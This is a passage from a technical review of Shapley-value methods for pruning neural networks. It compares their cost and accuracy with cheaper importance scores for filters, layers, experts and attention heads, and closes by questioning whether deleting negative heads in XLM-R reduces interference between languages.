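Ghorbani and Zou use slightly different constants, which would require about 1,800 samples for the same head. They found the bounds were too loose, since estimates from adaptive sampling were already very close to those from much longer plain sampling.

The stated confidence still needs some care because *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) gives the theorem for a fixed number of independent samples. Checking the interval after every pass and stopping at the first favourable result makes a false alarm more likely. Testing 144 heads adds to the risk, since a one-sided error rate of 5% would mean about seven errors if every head were just at the limit. The real number is probably much lower because the bound is conservative.

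The intervals also measure different kinds of uncertainty. Held and Yang score every coalition for a language on the same 512 examples, so their interval reflects only variation between orders. If a head looks harmful only on those examples, more passes would not reveal it. Ghorbani and Zou draw a new batch of 128 images for each pass over Inception-v3, so their interval also reflects variation between images.

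### Computing costs and faster estimators

Even with both shortcuts, Held and Yang needed about $3.27 \times 10^{16}$ arithmetic operations, and accurate estimates took several days on one graphics processor. Calculating a gradient score, which measures how sensitive the loss is to each head's gate, took about $3.33 \times 10^{14}$ operations, roughly a hundredth as many. However, the score doesn't show whether a head helps or harms. Held and Yang therefore suggest using gradients to find the heads that matter, then calculating Shapley values only to learn whether those heads help or harm. This could miss some harmful heads but would probably find the worst.

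For Inception-v3, Ghorbani and Zou ran 3,000 passes, which took 21 hours on 100 machines with 12 processor cores each. They put the total at about $4.5 \times 10^{7}$ forward passes (runs of the network from input to output), but they also report that most passes ended before 1,500 filters were off, and 3,000 times 1,500 is only $4.5 \times 10^{6}$. Gradient methods are not always much faster. Neuron conductance, which adds up gradients over many small steps, took 19 hours on the same machines.

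Some newer estimators save time by restricting which interactions they consider. The pairwise method in *A Game Theoretic Free Energy Analysis of Higher Order Synergy* calculates its values from attention patterns recorded once, without rerunning the model for each coalition. This works because its score is entropy, whereas measuring accuracy would require switching heads off.

In *Efficient Shapley Value-based Non-Uniform Pruning of Large Language Models*, Sun, Yu and colleagues (2025) estimate each layer's Shapley value by testing it with different combinations of its neighbouring layers while keeping all other layers on. They argue that combinations with few or widely separated layers distort the values because such networks skip essential intermediate processing. With a window of five layers, the method needs 512 combinations for LLaMA-7B instead of about 4.3 billion.

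They use the values to decide how many weights to remove from each layer, so they don't test whether the method can identify harmful layers. With half the weights of LLaMA-7B removed by Wanda, an established pruning method, perplexity was 7.06 using the window and 7.11 using an existing Shapley estimator. When they removed the smallest weights from another model, OPT-6.7B, perplexity was 308 using the window and 661 using the existing estimator. But that result depended on the window size, with windows of three and seven layers giving 525 and 662 respectively, so the main benefit of the method is that it needs less computation.

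## Do Shapley rankings shrink networks better than cheaper scores?

Shapley rankings usually shrink networks better than scores that take less computation when researchers remove many components and can't retrain the network afterwards. Full retraining makes the choice of ranking matter much less, and simpler tests do about as well when researchers remove only a few components. The order of the positive values matters more for shrinking a network than for repairing it, because reaching a target size requires removing components that help a little as well as those that harm.

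### Rank, cut and fine-tune

To prune a large trained network for size, researchers score every component, remove the lowest-scoring ones until the network fits a budget, such as half its filters, and then often fine-tune it, which means training the remaining weights a little longer. Ancona and colleagues describe the usual procedure as pruning one layer at a time, starting nearest the output, and fine-tuning after each layer. Pruning every layer at once can do damage that fine-tuning cannot undo.

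The cheaper scores differ in how much of the network they take into account:

| Score | What it measures | Can it be negative? |
|---|---|---|
| Weight size | Sum of the absolute values of the component's weights | No |
| Share of zero activations | How often the component outputs something other than zero | No |
| Gradient sensitivity | How strongly the loss reacts to a tiny change in the component's output | No |
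| Taylor expansion | Estimated size of the change in loss if the output fell to zero | No |
| Leave-one-out | Measured change in loss when the component is switched off | Yes |
| Random choice | Nothing | – |

The Taylor score multiplies a component's output $z_i$ by the gradient of the loss $L$ with respect to that output. The product extends the slope of the loss at the current output in a straight line down to zero. The score is the average absolute value over the examples $x$ in a dataset $D$:

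$$R_i = \frac{1}{|D|} \sum_{x \in D} \left| \frac{\partial L(x)}{\partial z_i} \cdot z_i(x) \right|$$

For a filter, the products are first averaged over all positions in its grid.

### A network of four neurons

Ancona and colleagues show how these scores go wrong with a network small enough to check by hand. It outputs the larger of two numbers, $x_1$ and $x_2$, each drawn evenly from 0 to 10:

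$$\max(x_1, x_2) = \underbrace{\tfrac12 \max(0,\, x_2 - x_1)}_{A} + \underbrace{\tfrac12 \max(0,\, x_1 - x_2)}_{B} + \underbrace{\tfrac12 \max(0,\, x_1 + x_2)}_{C} + \underbrace{0}_{D}$$

Neuron D is active, but the weight on its output is zero, so it has no effect. A and B matter equally, each on half of the inputs, and C matters on all of them. A good score should therefore be zero for D, equal and positive for A and B, and higher for C.

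Weight size and the share of zero activations both give D a positive score, because neither depends on what happens to a neuron's output in later layers. Weight size also gives A and B different scores because their incoming weights differ in size, even though later weights make up for the difference. The two gradient scores rank A, B and C no higher than D, because the network is already perfect, so its squared error is at its minimum and the gradient is zero for every neuron.

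Shapley values and leave-one-out effects both pass the test. Here they are measured as the rise in mean squared error when a neuron is switched off:

| Neuron | Leave-one-out | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|
| A | 2.08 | 6.25 |
| B | 2.08 | 6.25 |
| C | 29.17 | 37.50 |
| D | 0 | 0 |
| **Total** | **33.33** | **50** |

As before, only the Shapley values add up to the full amount, which here is the error of 50 with every neuron off. But the two methods rank the neurons in the same order, so the example supports measuring the effect of switching off a component, not specifically averaging over coalitions.

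### Scores that discard the sign

The first four scores in the list cannot identify a harmful component because they are never negative. Comparing them with Shapley values therefore tests two things at once, keeping the sign and averaging over coalitions. A signed gradient score would be a fairer baseline.

*Entropy Meets Importance* (Choi, Son and colleagues, 2025) defines the standard gradient score for an attention head as the average absolute value of $\partial L / \partial m_h$, where $m_h$ is the head's gate. Without the absolute value, a positive average means that closing the gate slightly would reduce the loss, so the head is probably harmful. This signed average is a rough estimate of the leave-one-out effect, and computing it for every head takes only one forward and backward pass per batch of examples.

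Researchers drop the sign, however, because the signed term tends to zero in a well-trained network, as Adamczewski and colleagues note. Scaling down a head's output has the same effect as scaling down the weights applied to it, and training has already adjusted those weights until small changes no longer reduce the average loss. The signed score is therefore least informative on data like the training data, the kind people usually want a compressed network to handle. It could be more useful on examples that the network handles badly, such as text in an underrepresented language.

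### Image classifiers with little data

Ancona and colleagues compared the rankings on VGG16, an image classifier that reached 93.3% accuracy on the small photographs of CIFAR-10. They removed the filters of one layer at a time in ranked order, leaving the other layers whole, and measured how far the test loss rose above that of the intact network. The average rise over all removals and layers gives the area under the loss curve, where lower is better:

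| Ranking | CIFAR-10 | Fashion-MNIST (pictures of clothing) |
|---|---|---|
| Share of zero activations | 0.56 | 0.30 |
| Random | 0.48 | 0.29 |
| Gradient sensitivity | 0.47 | 0.24 |
| Taylor expansion | 0.47 | 0.20 |
| Weight size | 0.47 | 0.19 |
| Shapley value | 0.31 | 0.11 |

On CIFAR-10, none of the scores that need less compute did noticeably better than chance, while the Shapley ranking cut the average damage by about a third. The comparison did not include leave-one-out. The Shapley ranking also used the cautious rule of adding twice the standard deviation to the mean, which may explain part of its advantage.

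A second test imitated a company that has a trained network but not its training data. The researchers computed the scores on 100 images set aside from the test set, pruned the network layer by layer without fine-tuning, and measured accuracy on the remaining test images. They removed 25% or 50% of the filters and neurons in each pruned layer of the CIFAR-10 network, and 20% or 40% in a network that identifies 200 species of birds. The Shapley ranking did best in all four cases. Random choice came second at the 25% level on CIFAR-10 but did poorly on birds, where the Taylor score came second, so someone using a method that takes less compute would not know in advance which one to choose.

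Shapley rankings have less of an advantage when training data is available. Earlier work had found that with enough fine-tuning, networks recover equally well whichever ranking is used to choose the cuts, even a random one. Ancona and colleagues also found that the gaps between rankings narrowed as they fine-tuned on more data. With enough training, the remaining weights can compensate for the loss of a filter that should have been kept.

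### Compression followed by full retraining

This makes the compression results of Adamczewski and colleagues hard to credit to the ranking, because they retrained every pruned network on the entire training set. Their results on CIFAR-10 are nevertheless good:

| Network | Pruning method | Test error | Operations per image | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | None | 5.36% | 313.7 million | 15 million |
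| VGG-16 | Shapley, lighter cut | 5.67% | 109.0 million | 3.7 million |
| VGG-16 | Shapley, deeper cut | 7.91% | 43.0 million | 0.68 million |
| VGG-16 | HRank | 8.77% | 73.7 million | 1.78 million |
| ResNet-56 | None | 7.05% | 127.4 million | 0.86 million |
| ResNet-56 | Shapley | 6.82% | 46.4 million | 0.34 million |
| ResNet-56 | RRCP | 6.52% | 62.4 million | 0.35 million |

On VGG-16, the deeper Shapley cut produced a smaller, faster and more accurate network than HRank, which scores filters by their output grids. On ResNet-56, RRCP, a method built on random channel pruning, had the lowest error, but its network needs about a third more operations than the Shapley one. On ResNet-50, a larger classifier for everyday photographs, Shapley pruning removed 58.3% of the operations and left an error of 25.20%, while the rival method ResRep removed 54.5% and left an error of 23.85%, practically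 the same as the unpruned network's.

Adamczewski and colleagues also report the best result from three ways of estimating Shapley values, and the methods they compare differ in more than their rankings. A cleaner test would keep the retraining and the budget for each layer the same and change only the ranking. Their overlap test, described earlier, comes closer because it involved no retraining. In a layer of ten channels, exact Shapley values beat leave-one-out only slightly (0.944 against 0.916). In a layer of twenty, where exact values were impractical to compute, leave-one-out and the estimated Shapley values both did much worse. The small lead in the ten-channel layer disappeared when Shapley values were estimated by regression, which scored the same as leave-one-out in both layers (0.916 and 0.33).

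### Removing layers from language models

Large language models are a better test of rankings, since many users cannot afford to retrain them. Ding and colleagues used their surrogate model to rank the 32 layers of LLaMA-2-7B, then removed the lowest-ranked ones without retraining. Every method they tested computed its scores from the same ten short texts. Comparing their ranking with three of its rivals shows how much the extra computation helps. Shortened-LLaMA ranks layers once by how much perplexity rises when each one is removed, which is a leave-one-out test. ShortGPT ranks them by how little they change the signal passing through. SLEB removes one layer at a time and scores the remaining layers again after each removal.

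| Layers removed | Shortened-LLaMA | ShortGPT | SLEB | Shapley |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 16.7 | 16.7 | 14.2 | 14.7 |
| 6 | 36.4 | 36.4 | 19.5 | 18.9 |
| 9 | 82.0 | 82.0 | 27.5 | 24.6 |
| 12 | 304.5 | 158.0 | 58.1 | 38.1 |

The figures are perplexities on Wikipedia articles, where lower is better. Most of the improvement over a single leave-one-out ranking comes from accounting for interactions between layers in some way. SLEB does this by testing every remaining layer before each of 12 removals, which takes 318 runs over the texts, compared with the 8,000 coalitions used for the Shapley ranking.

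The additional gain from Shapley values is fairly dependable when nine layers are removed. When Ding and colleagues varied the texts and the number of coalitions, perplexity stayed between 24.6 and 25.8, always below SLEB's 27.5. With 12 layers removed, the same variations produced perplexities from 38 to 62, and the headline figure of 38.1 is at the bottom of that range. In one test on the newer LLaMA-3-8B, also with 12 layers removed, the Shapley ranking did worse than SLEB on Wikipedia, with a perplexity of 305 compared with 127, although it did better on two other collections of text.

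The Shapley ranking leads most clearly when the pruned model is already badly damaged. LLaMA-2-7B averages 61.9% on a set of standard tests. With nine layers removed, the Shapley version averages 46.9% and the SLEB version 45.4%. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam where guessing would score about 25%, the Shapley version scores 27.3%, while ShortGPT's version scores 38.1% despite its much higher perplexity. Ding and colleagues rank layers by perplexity, and a layer can matter for exam questions but have little effect on predicting ordinary text.

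Some of this damage comes from removing whole layers. When Ding and colleagues removed 37.5% of the weights of LLaMA-2-7B as 12 complete layers, the model had a perplexity of 38.1 and produced 57.9 tokens (words or parts of words) per second. Removing the same share as scattered single weights with SparseGPT, an established method, gave a perplexity of 13.6 but only 38.6 tokens per second.

### Cutting some layers harder than others

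Instead of removing layers, Sun and colleagues keep all of them and use their Shapley values to decide how many single weights each one loses. The score function is one divided by perplexity, so higher is better. If the target is to remove a share $\rho$ of all weights, layer $t$ loses the share

$$\rho_t = \rho - a_t + \operatorname{mean}(a), \qquad a_t = 2\lambda \, \frac{\varphi_t - \min(\varphi)}{\max(\varphi) - \min(\varphi)}$$

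With $\lambda = 0.1$, the most valuable layer loses 20 percentage points less of its weights than the least valuable one. An existing method then chooses which weights to remove within each layer. The sign of a layer's value makes no difference, because the formula uses only the layer's position between the lowest and highest values. A layer that harms the model therefore loses more of its weights but stays in the network.

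The uneven cuts help a great deal when most of the weights must go:

| Perplexity of LLaMA-7B (complete: 5.68) | Equal cuts | Shapley-based cuts |
|---|---|---|
| 50% removed, Wanda | 7.09 | 7.06 |
| 50% removed, SparseGPT | 6.87 | 6.83 |
| 70% removed, Wanda | 70.84 | 34.95 |
| 70% removed, SparseGPT | 18.42 | 15.10 |

The method for picking weights still matters more than how the cuts are divided among layers. At 70% sparsity, SparseGPT with equal cuts is far better than Wanda with Shapley-based ones. At 50%, Sun and colleagues also tested OWL, which sets each layer's share by counting unusually large values. OWL's perplexities, 7.09 with Wanda and 6.88 with SparseGPT, are no better than those of equal cuts, but Shapley-based shares lower them by less than 1%. On a smaller model, OPT-2.7B, Shapley-based shares made SparseGPT worse, raising perplexity from 12.06 to 12.98.

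### Removing experts

Many recent language models are mixtures of experts. Each layer contains many small networks, called experts, and a router picks a few of them for each token. The unused experts take no computing time but still take up memory, so removing some lets the model run with less memory.

Zhang (2026), in *SHAPE*, treats the experts in a layer as players. Scoring coalitions by switching experts off would be slow, so Zhang records which groups the router picks while the complete model works through 25 examples of a task. The score $v(A)$ of a group $A$ is the number of times the router picked exactly that group. To estimate the score of the group without expert $i$, Zhang counts the distinct groups that contain all the other members, $N_{iA}$, and multiplies by a scaling factor $\alpha_i$. With $k$ experts in each group, the expert's value is the average over its groups of

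$$\frac{1}{k}\left[ v(A) - \alpha_i N_{iA} \right]$$

Zhang sets $\alpha_i$ low enough that this difference is never negative, reasoning that a group should not be worth less than part of itself. This assumes that no expert is harmful. The values also depend only on the router's choices, so an expert could rank high even if it made the answers worse whenever the router picked it.

For removing experts that the router can do without, the method works well. Zhang tested it on Qwen3-30B-A3B with seven benchmarks, pruning the model separately for each one:

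| Average score (complete model: 82.9) | 20% of experts removed | 40% removed |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 50.4 | 28.8 |
| How often the router picks the expert | 72.2 | 57.3 |
| REAP (scores experts separately from their activity) | 81.9 | 74.2 |
| EASY-EP (scores experts using examples of the task) | 82.4 | 79.1 |
| SHAPE | 82.4 | 81.3 |

SHAPE's lead over EASY-EP at 40% comes almost entirely from one benchmark, GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 hard science questions. SHAPE scores 67.7 on it, EASY-EP 53.1 and the complete model 58.6. On the other six benchmarks, SHAPE averages 83.6 and EASY-EP 83.4. SHAPE's score also depends on how many experts each layer keeps. Zhang lets each layer keep as many as it needs to retain a set share of its total value. Keeping an equal number in every layer, with the same values, lowers the average at 40% from 81.3 to 79.6.

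Interactions between experts can be modelled without Shapley values. In *Higher-order pruning of experts in mixture-of-experts language models*, Tseng, Kaul and colleagues (2026) derive an upper limit on the error that pruning causes and choose which experts to prune by minimising it. Their formula includes a term for each pair of experts, and without those terms it reduces to REAP. On three models of up to 122 billion weights, their method pruned better than existing methods, especially when many experts were removed and on long agentic tasks. Shapley-based pruning of experts therefore has to beat methods that model interactions directly, as well as those that score each expert alone.

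### Entropy is not performance

Like SHAPE, the entropy-based ranking of attention heads mentioned in the background cannot identify a harmful component. *A Game-Theoretic Free Energy Analysis of Higher-Order Synergy in Attention Heads* (Bouchaffra, 2026) scores a coalition by the joint entropy of the positions its heads attend to most, which measures variety rather than accuracy. Adding a head can never reduce joint entropy, so no head can have a negative value.

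The pruning formula also differs from the Shapley value. It adds half the information a head shares with each other head to that head's own entropy, but the Shapley value of this game would subtract that half. Suppose two heads are exact copies with an entropy of 4 each, and a third, independent head also has an entropy of 4. The Shapley values are 2, 2 and 4, because the copies split the credit. Bouchaffra's formula gives 6, 6 and 4, so the independent head would be pruned first.

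Another problem with the measurements is that nearly every pair of heads in BERT's first layer shares 6.215 units of information, the natural logarithm of the number of examples (500). Any two heads would get this value if each produced a different pattern on every example, so the figure probably reflects the sample size and reveals little about the heads.

The ranking still beat random choice for larger cuts. Using it to remove 20% of GPT-2's heads raised perplexity from 28.4 to 33.4, compared with about 38.0 for random removal. For cuts of up to about 12%, random removal was sometimes better. Bouchaffra did not compare the ranking with any other method.

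Choi and colleagues instead use entropy to measure how widely a head spreads its attention within a single text, and they protect heads with low entropy, which concentrate on a few words. Pruning BERT by the gradient score alone had removed heads that focused on the words revealing whether a review was positive, and accuracy then fell sharply. Combining the gradient score with entropy improved model quality by up to 15.2%, although they tuned the balance between the two for each task and pruning level.

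### A strong rival for attention heads

An even simpler attention score works well on recent models. The weights that a head assigns to the words of a text must add up to one, so a head with nothing useful to attend to must still put its weight somewhere. Many heads put it on the marker that opens every text. *Garbage Attention in Large Language Models* (Sok, Yeom and colleagues, 2026) ranks heads by the average weight they give to this marker and removes the highest-scoring heads first.

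At a pruning ratio of 12.5%, Gemma-3-4B pruned by Shapley rankings averaged 64.1% accuracy on eight multiple-choice tests, compared with 64.8% for the complete model and 59.4% for a model pruned with a structured version of Wanda. At 25%, Gemma-3-12B fell from 71.6% to 69.4% with Shapley rankings and to 57.3% with Wanda. Pruning lowered scores more on harder tasks. At 12.5%, Qwen3-4B lost less than a point on the multiple-choice tests, but its score on school mathematics problems dropped from 86.1% to 31.7%.

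Sok and colleagues did not compare their ranking with Shapley values, but for whole layers the two can be compared indirectly because both were tested against ShortGPT. When Sok and colleagues removed a quarter of the layers of Llama-3.1-8B, perplexity was 2,018 with their score and 7,211 with ShortGPT. When Ding and colleagues removed nine of the 32 layers of the closely related LLaMA-3-8B, perplexity was 45 with Shapley values and 2,550 with ShortGPT. The tests differ in their details, but a gap this large suggests that Shapley values are much better for choosing layers. The experiments on heads have no shared method that would allow such a comparison, and the attention score has the advantage of needing only a record of the complete model's attention.

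### When the extra computation pays

Shapley values are easiest to justify for removing whole layers, because there are few layers, they interact strongly, and the half-hour of computing is done only once for a model that may run for months. The computation is worthwhile when at least a fifth of the layers must go and retraining is impossible. For removing two or three layers, rescoring the remaining layers after each removal works just as well and takes far fewer runs.

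Filters in a small image classifier are also quick to rank. Ancona and colleagues needed at most 22 seconds per layer for five random orders on 100 images. The ranking is worth that time when training data is scarce, but the time is better spent on fine-tuning when data is plentiful. For the heads of a large language model, precise Shapley estimates can take days, so the attention score and a signed gradient are the sensible first choices until someone tests all three methods on the same model.

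Anyone who estimates Shapley values can also check the resulting ranking against the random networks already scored for the estimate. Ding and colleagues scored about 1,600 random networks at each of five sizes before training their surrogate. The best of those with 21 layers is already a pruned model with 11 layers removed, so a ranking that can't produce a better one wasn't worth computing.

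## Does removing negative attention heads reduce interference between languages?

Removing negative attention heads made a multilingual model more accurate in most of the languages tested, but the evidence that this reduced interference between languages is weak. Held and Yang, who make both claims, never compared their model with one that handles a single language. The deleted heads may instead have been poorly suited to the task the model had just learned, which would explain several of the results at least as well.

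### Two explanations of interference

Interference is the performance that a model loses in one language because it also handles others. Wang, Lipton and Tsvetkov (2020), in *On Negative Interference in Multilingual Models*, measured it directly. They trained small transformers from scratch, some on one language and some on that language plus English, and compared them on the same tasks. The languages were Arabic, French, Russian, Hindi, Swahili and Telugu, though not every task covered all six. The scores below are averages out of 100:

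| Task | One language | With English | With English, separate feed-forward layers | With English, separate attention layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding names | 86.9 | 84.7 | 86.5 | 84.8 |
| Part-of-speech tagging | 91.4 | 88.4 | 90.5 | 89.6 |
| Answering questions | 62.0 | 58.6 | 60.9 | 59.4 |

Only Swahili did better when paired with English. Telugu, with about 300,000 sentences of training text, lost almost six points on each of the first two tasks, so interference also affects languages with little data.

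Wang and colleagues attribute the loss to limited capacity, since the languages compete for a fixed number of weights. Early in training, Arabic or French text pushed the shared weights in directions partly opposed to those for English, whereas two batches of English text pushed them in similar directions. The researchers also identified which parts of a trained bilingual model each language could do without, and found some that English needed but Arabic did not.

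Giving each language its own feed-forward layers, the parts of a transformer that hold its neurons, recovered most of the lost performance. Separate attention layers helped less. Both changes severely reduced the model's ability to learn a task in one language and perform it in another. With separate feed-forward layers, the average score for finding names in a language with no training examples for that task fell from 57.4 to 13.8.

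Held and Yang doubt that limited capacity fully explains interference between languages, because trained transformers seem to have spare attention heads. Earlier researchers had removed up to 40% of a model's heads without losing accuracy on an English task. Held and Yang propose that some components specialise in the patterns of one language and add noise when the model processes another.

Language-specific parts exist under both explanations, but the expected effect of deleting a head differs. Deleting a head frees room that other languages can use only after the remaining weights are retrained, whereas removing a source of noise should raise accuracy immediately. An immediate gain therefore favours the noise explanation, provided that the noise comes from other languages.

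### One model, fifteen languages

Held and Yang took XLM-R Base, a model pretrained on text in about 100 languages, and fine-tuned a separate copy for each of two tasks using only English examples. For each test language, they then estimated the Shapley values of the model's 144 attention heads using 512 labelled examples from that language's development data. They removed every head whose value was negative with high confidence, left the remaining weights unchanged, and measured accuracy on separate test data.

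The first task, XNLI, is to decide whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither. Guessing would be right about a third of the time. The test contains the same set of about 5,000 sentence pairs in 15 languages, so differences between languages do not come from differences in content. The second task is to label each word in a sentence with its part of speech, such as noun or verb. It covers 13 of the languages, each with its own sentences, and the test sets range from 500 to 22,400 sentences.

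For comparison, Held and Yang also deleted the same number of heads using two other methods. In one, they chose the heads at random and averaged the results over ten random choices. In the other, they chose the heads by the unsigned gradient score described in the previous section.

### Gains on inference

The Shapley deletions raised accuracy on XNLI in all 15 languages, by 1.59 points on average. The gain was statistically significant in 12 of them, the exceptions being Greek, Spanish and Swahili. The last column gives the result of deleting the four heads that were negative for English, whatever the test language:

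| Language | Heads removed | Complete model | Random | Gradient | Shapley | English heads removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 4 | 84.1 | 81.5 | 84.3 | 85.1 | 85.1 |
| Arabic | 6 | 70.6 | 67.2 | 71.0 | 72.0 | 72.0 |
| Bulgarian | 6 | 76.7 | 72.7 | 77.3 | 77.8 | 77.8 |
| German | 5 | 76.8 | 72.7 | 77.4 | 78.3 | 79.4 |
| Greek | 4 | 75.4 | 71.3 | 72.8 | 76.3 | 76.3 |
| Spanish | 5 | 79.8 | 75.5 | 80.2 | 80.6 | 80.6 |
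| French | 5 | 77.7 | 73.0 | 78.4 | 79.7 | 79.7 |
| Hindi | 7 | 70.0 | 66.3 | 71.5 | 71.5 | 71.5 |
| Russian | 5 | 74.7 | 70.5 | 75.2 | 76.5 | 76.5 |
| Swahili | 5 | 63.4 | 63.5 | 63.1 | 63.8 | 63.3 |
| Thai | 7 | 70.6 | 67.4 | 70.7 | 73.3 | 73.1 |
| Turkish | 5 | 71.9 | 68.4 | 71.7 | 73.2 | 73.1 |
| Urdu | 6 | 65.9 | 61.6 | 66.9 | 67.6 | 68.4 |
| Vietnamese | 6 | 73.3 | 69.7 | 73.3 | 75.3 | 75.2 |
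| Chinese | 9 | 73.5 | 70.8 | 77.2 | 77.2 | 76.3 |
| **Mean** | **5.7** | **73.6** | **70.1** | **74.1** | **75.2** | **75.2** |

Removing heads at random lowered performance by about 3.5 points on average, so the choice of heads mattered. Choosing them by gradient score raised performance by 0.4 points on average, but the effect was erratic, with Chinese gaining 3.7 points and Greek losing 2.6.

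Held and Yang also kept deleting heads in ranked order to see how long the benefit lasted. Accuracy on XNLI stayed above that of the complete model for the first six deletions, which is consistent with the four to nine heads selected by the sign rule. With 44% of the heads left, accuracy under the Shapley ranking was 12.2 points higher than under the gradient ranking and 20.9 points higher than under random deletion. Averaged over all pruning levels, the Shapley ranking was only 0.6 points better than the gradient ranking. The gradient ranking was better once more than 80% of the heads were deleted, but by then neither model was much better than guessing.

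### The English deletions work almost everywhere

Deleting the attention heads that were negative for English worked as well on average as choosing deletions separately for each language. Both raised accuracy by 1.59 points. German and Urdu did better with the English choice, five languages did slightly worse, and the other eight, including English, scored the same. If each language had its own set of interfering heads, the deletions chosen for that language should have worked best.

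This is useful for anyone who wants a better model, because the English deletions require no labelled examples in the target language. It is also a little strange, because in Arabic, Bulgarian, Spanish, French, Hindi and Russian, the tailored deletions removed one to three more heads than the English ones, yet accuracy was identical to a tenth of a point, or about five answers. The extra deletions seem to have changed almost nothing, even though the method had classified each of those heads as harmful.

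The English choice transfers because the heads' Shapley values rank them similarly in most languages. Held and Yang compared these values between languages with Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when two lists put the heads in the same order and 0 when the orders are unrelated. The correlations were high for every pair of languages except those with Swahili. Swahili had the least text of the 15 languages in XLM-R's original training data, and Held and Yang leave open whether its different values reflect the language itself or the shortage of data.

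### Layer 6, head 5

The fifth head of layer 6 accounts for much of this pattern. It had a positive value for Swahili and a strongly negative one for each of the other 14 languages, ranking among the two most negative heads for all 14. Held and Yang think its removal is the main reason the English deletions work so widely. The sign rule left it in place for Swahili, the language that gained least from its own deletions. A further test would be to delete this head alone and measure the gain in each language.

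Held and Yang present the head as one that helps Swahili but interferes with every other language. In one Swahili example, it linked the ending "ishi" in two forms of the verb "to live", which XLM-R had tokenized incorrectly. They rarely saw this link in other Swahili examples, so they looked for a difference across the whole dataset.

Heads often attend to the markers that separate sentences, and earlier researchers had suggested that they do so when the pattern they have learned does not apply. For this head, every word attended mainly to separators in 56% of the Swahili inputs, compared with an average of 41% in the other languages (standard deviation 4.3 points). The head therefore appears to be inactive more often in Swahili, the one language it is supposed to serve, than in the others.

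Held and Yang conclude that the head captures a rare Swahili pattern and more often adds noise elsewhere. The head could instead have no special function in Swahili and merely do less harm there because it is inactive more often. But that would explain a value near zero better than a positive one, so the positive value supports Held and Yang. However, the English deletions lowered Swahili accuracy by only 0.1 points, which is not a significant change. If the head is useful for Swahili, its contribution is small, unless the other three deletions happened to make up for its loss.

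Some heads instead seem to do the same job in every language. In the published paper, four heads rank among the 20 most valuable for all 15 languages. The highest-ranked, head 9 of layer 2, links words in one sentence to near-synonyms in the other. The 2022 preprint by Held and Yang lists only two such heads and gives head 8 of layer 4 as its example. Both versions report the same accuracies after deletion, so the revision changed the ranking of helpful heads but not the results for harmful ones.

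### Tagging and the 24.7% figure

Part-of-speech tagging produced both the largest gain and the clearest sign that the method has limits. Six of the 13 languages improved, all significantly:

| Language | Heads removed | Complete model | Random | Gradient | Shapley |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic | 4 | 75.1 | 74.3 | 75.1 | 76.6 |
| Greek | 4 | 71.5 | 71.8 | 71.1 | 72.8 |
| French | 2 | 81.3 | 81.4 | 81.1 | 82.6 |
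| Hindi | 2 | 73.9 | 73.7 | 73.8 | 75.6 |
| Urdu | 4 | 67.3 | 67.5 | 67.3 | 69.5 |
| Chinese | 18 | 50.2 | 55.3 | 48.9 | 62.6 |

In the other seven languages, including English, no head was negative, so nothing changed. English therefore had no deletions to transfer to other languages, so the approach that worked so well on XNLI could not be tried on tagging.

The largest gain given in the preprint's abstract, 24.7%, is a relative gain: the Chinese improvement of 12.4 points divided by the starting accuracy of 50.2%. The figure is missing from the published abstract but remains in the paper. The average gain in the six languages was 3.4 points, but without Chinese it was 1.6, about the same as on XNLI. With the negative heads removed, the model still mislabelled more than a third of Chinese words.

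### Interference or a poor fit to the task?

The gains are real, since Held and Yang measured them on examples they had not used to choose which heads to remove. But they have not established why those heads were harmful. Wang and colleagues could attribute a loss to interference because they had trained matching models without the second language. Held and Yang had no such comparison, so a negative head in their model might be harmful because of other languages, the fine-tuning, or a mismatch between the English training examples and the test language.

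The difference between the tasks points to fine-tuning as a cause. Both copies of XLM-R started from the same weights, with any interference left by multilingual training, yet German had five negative heads on inference and none on tagging. Held and Yang suggest that the interference in tagging may lie in the feed-forward layers, which they did not test and where Wang and colleagues had found that languages share less. That could explain why tagging has few negative heads, but not why the same attention heads interfere with German on inference. Perhaps a noisy head matters only for certain tasks, but it is at least as likely that fine-tuning on inference made some heads harmful in a way that fine-tuning on tagging did not.

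English also fits the interference explanation poorly. The model had just trained on English inference examples, yet its English score still rose by a full point when Held and Yang deleted four heads. Other languages could be responsible, but heads can be harmful even in a model of one language. Held and Yang cite earlier work in which deleting heads from BERT, a model of English, sometimes improved performance without further training.

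The Chinese tagging result is the most impressive, but also the hardest to attribute to particular heads. Deleting 18 heads at random raised accuracy from 50.2% to 55.3%, about two-fifths of the gain from deleting the 18 heads with negative Shapley values. Choosing heads by Shapley value added another 7.3 points, so the ranking was informative. But if random deletions help, the problem extends well beyond a few interfering heads. The full model handled Chinese so badly that removing heads almost anywhere improved its accuracy.

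A likely reason is the way XLM-R splits words into pieces. It puts a start symbol before each word, and in Chinese that symbol often becomes a separate piece with no content. *Subword Pooling Makes a Difference* (Ács, Kádár and Kornai, 2021) found that this happened to 86.6% of Chinese words but only 0.8% of English ones. Taggers commonly predict a word's label from its first piece. Ács and colleagues found that doing this in Chinese was much less accurate than other ways of combining the pieces, even though they had trained the tagger on Chinese.

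Held and Yang do not specify which piece of each word they used to predict its label. If they used the first, their model learned from English to predict labels from pieces of real words, but in Chinese it had to predict most labels from a start symbol that contained no part of the word. Deleting heads could change how much information about the word reached that symbol, and any resulting gain would be unrelated to interference. Repeating the experiment with the last piece of each word would be an easy way to settle this. Japanese would be a useful second case, since 92.9% of its words begin with a separate start symbol.

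The gradient baseline raises a similar doubt about inference in Chinese. It selects heads to which the loss is insensitive, ignoring sign, yet deleting nine of them raised accuracy to 77.2%, the same as with Shapley values. The two methods may have chosen many of the same heads, or removing any of several different sets may help. Either way, the Chinese gain doesn't show that a signed measure was necessary. Shapley values did do better across all 15 languages, so the sign is useful on the whole.

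A poor fit between the fine-tuned model and its test data explains more of these results than interference does. It accounts for the gain in English, the disappearance of negative heads when the task changes, and the benefit of random deletion in Chinese. It also fits the general pattern in tagging, where the six languages that improved started with an average accuracy of 69.9% and the seven that did not started with an average of 85.5%. Vietnamese is an exception, since it started at 66.3% but had no negative heads.

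Interference could still explain why layer 6, head 5 is harmful, and a controlled experiment could test this. Researchers could train one model on English alone and another on English and Swahili, fine-tune both on the same English examples, and compute Shapley values for each model's heads. If interference is the cause, the bilingual model should have more heads that harm English, and deleting them should narrow the gap between the two models.

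### Later work on larger models

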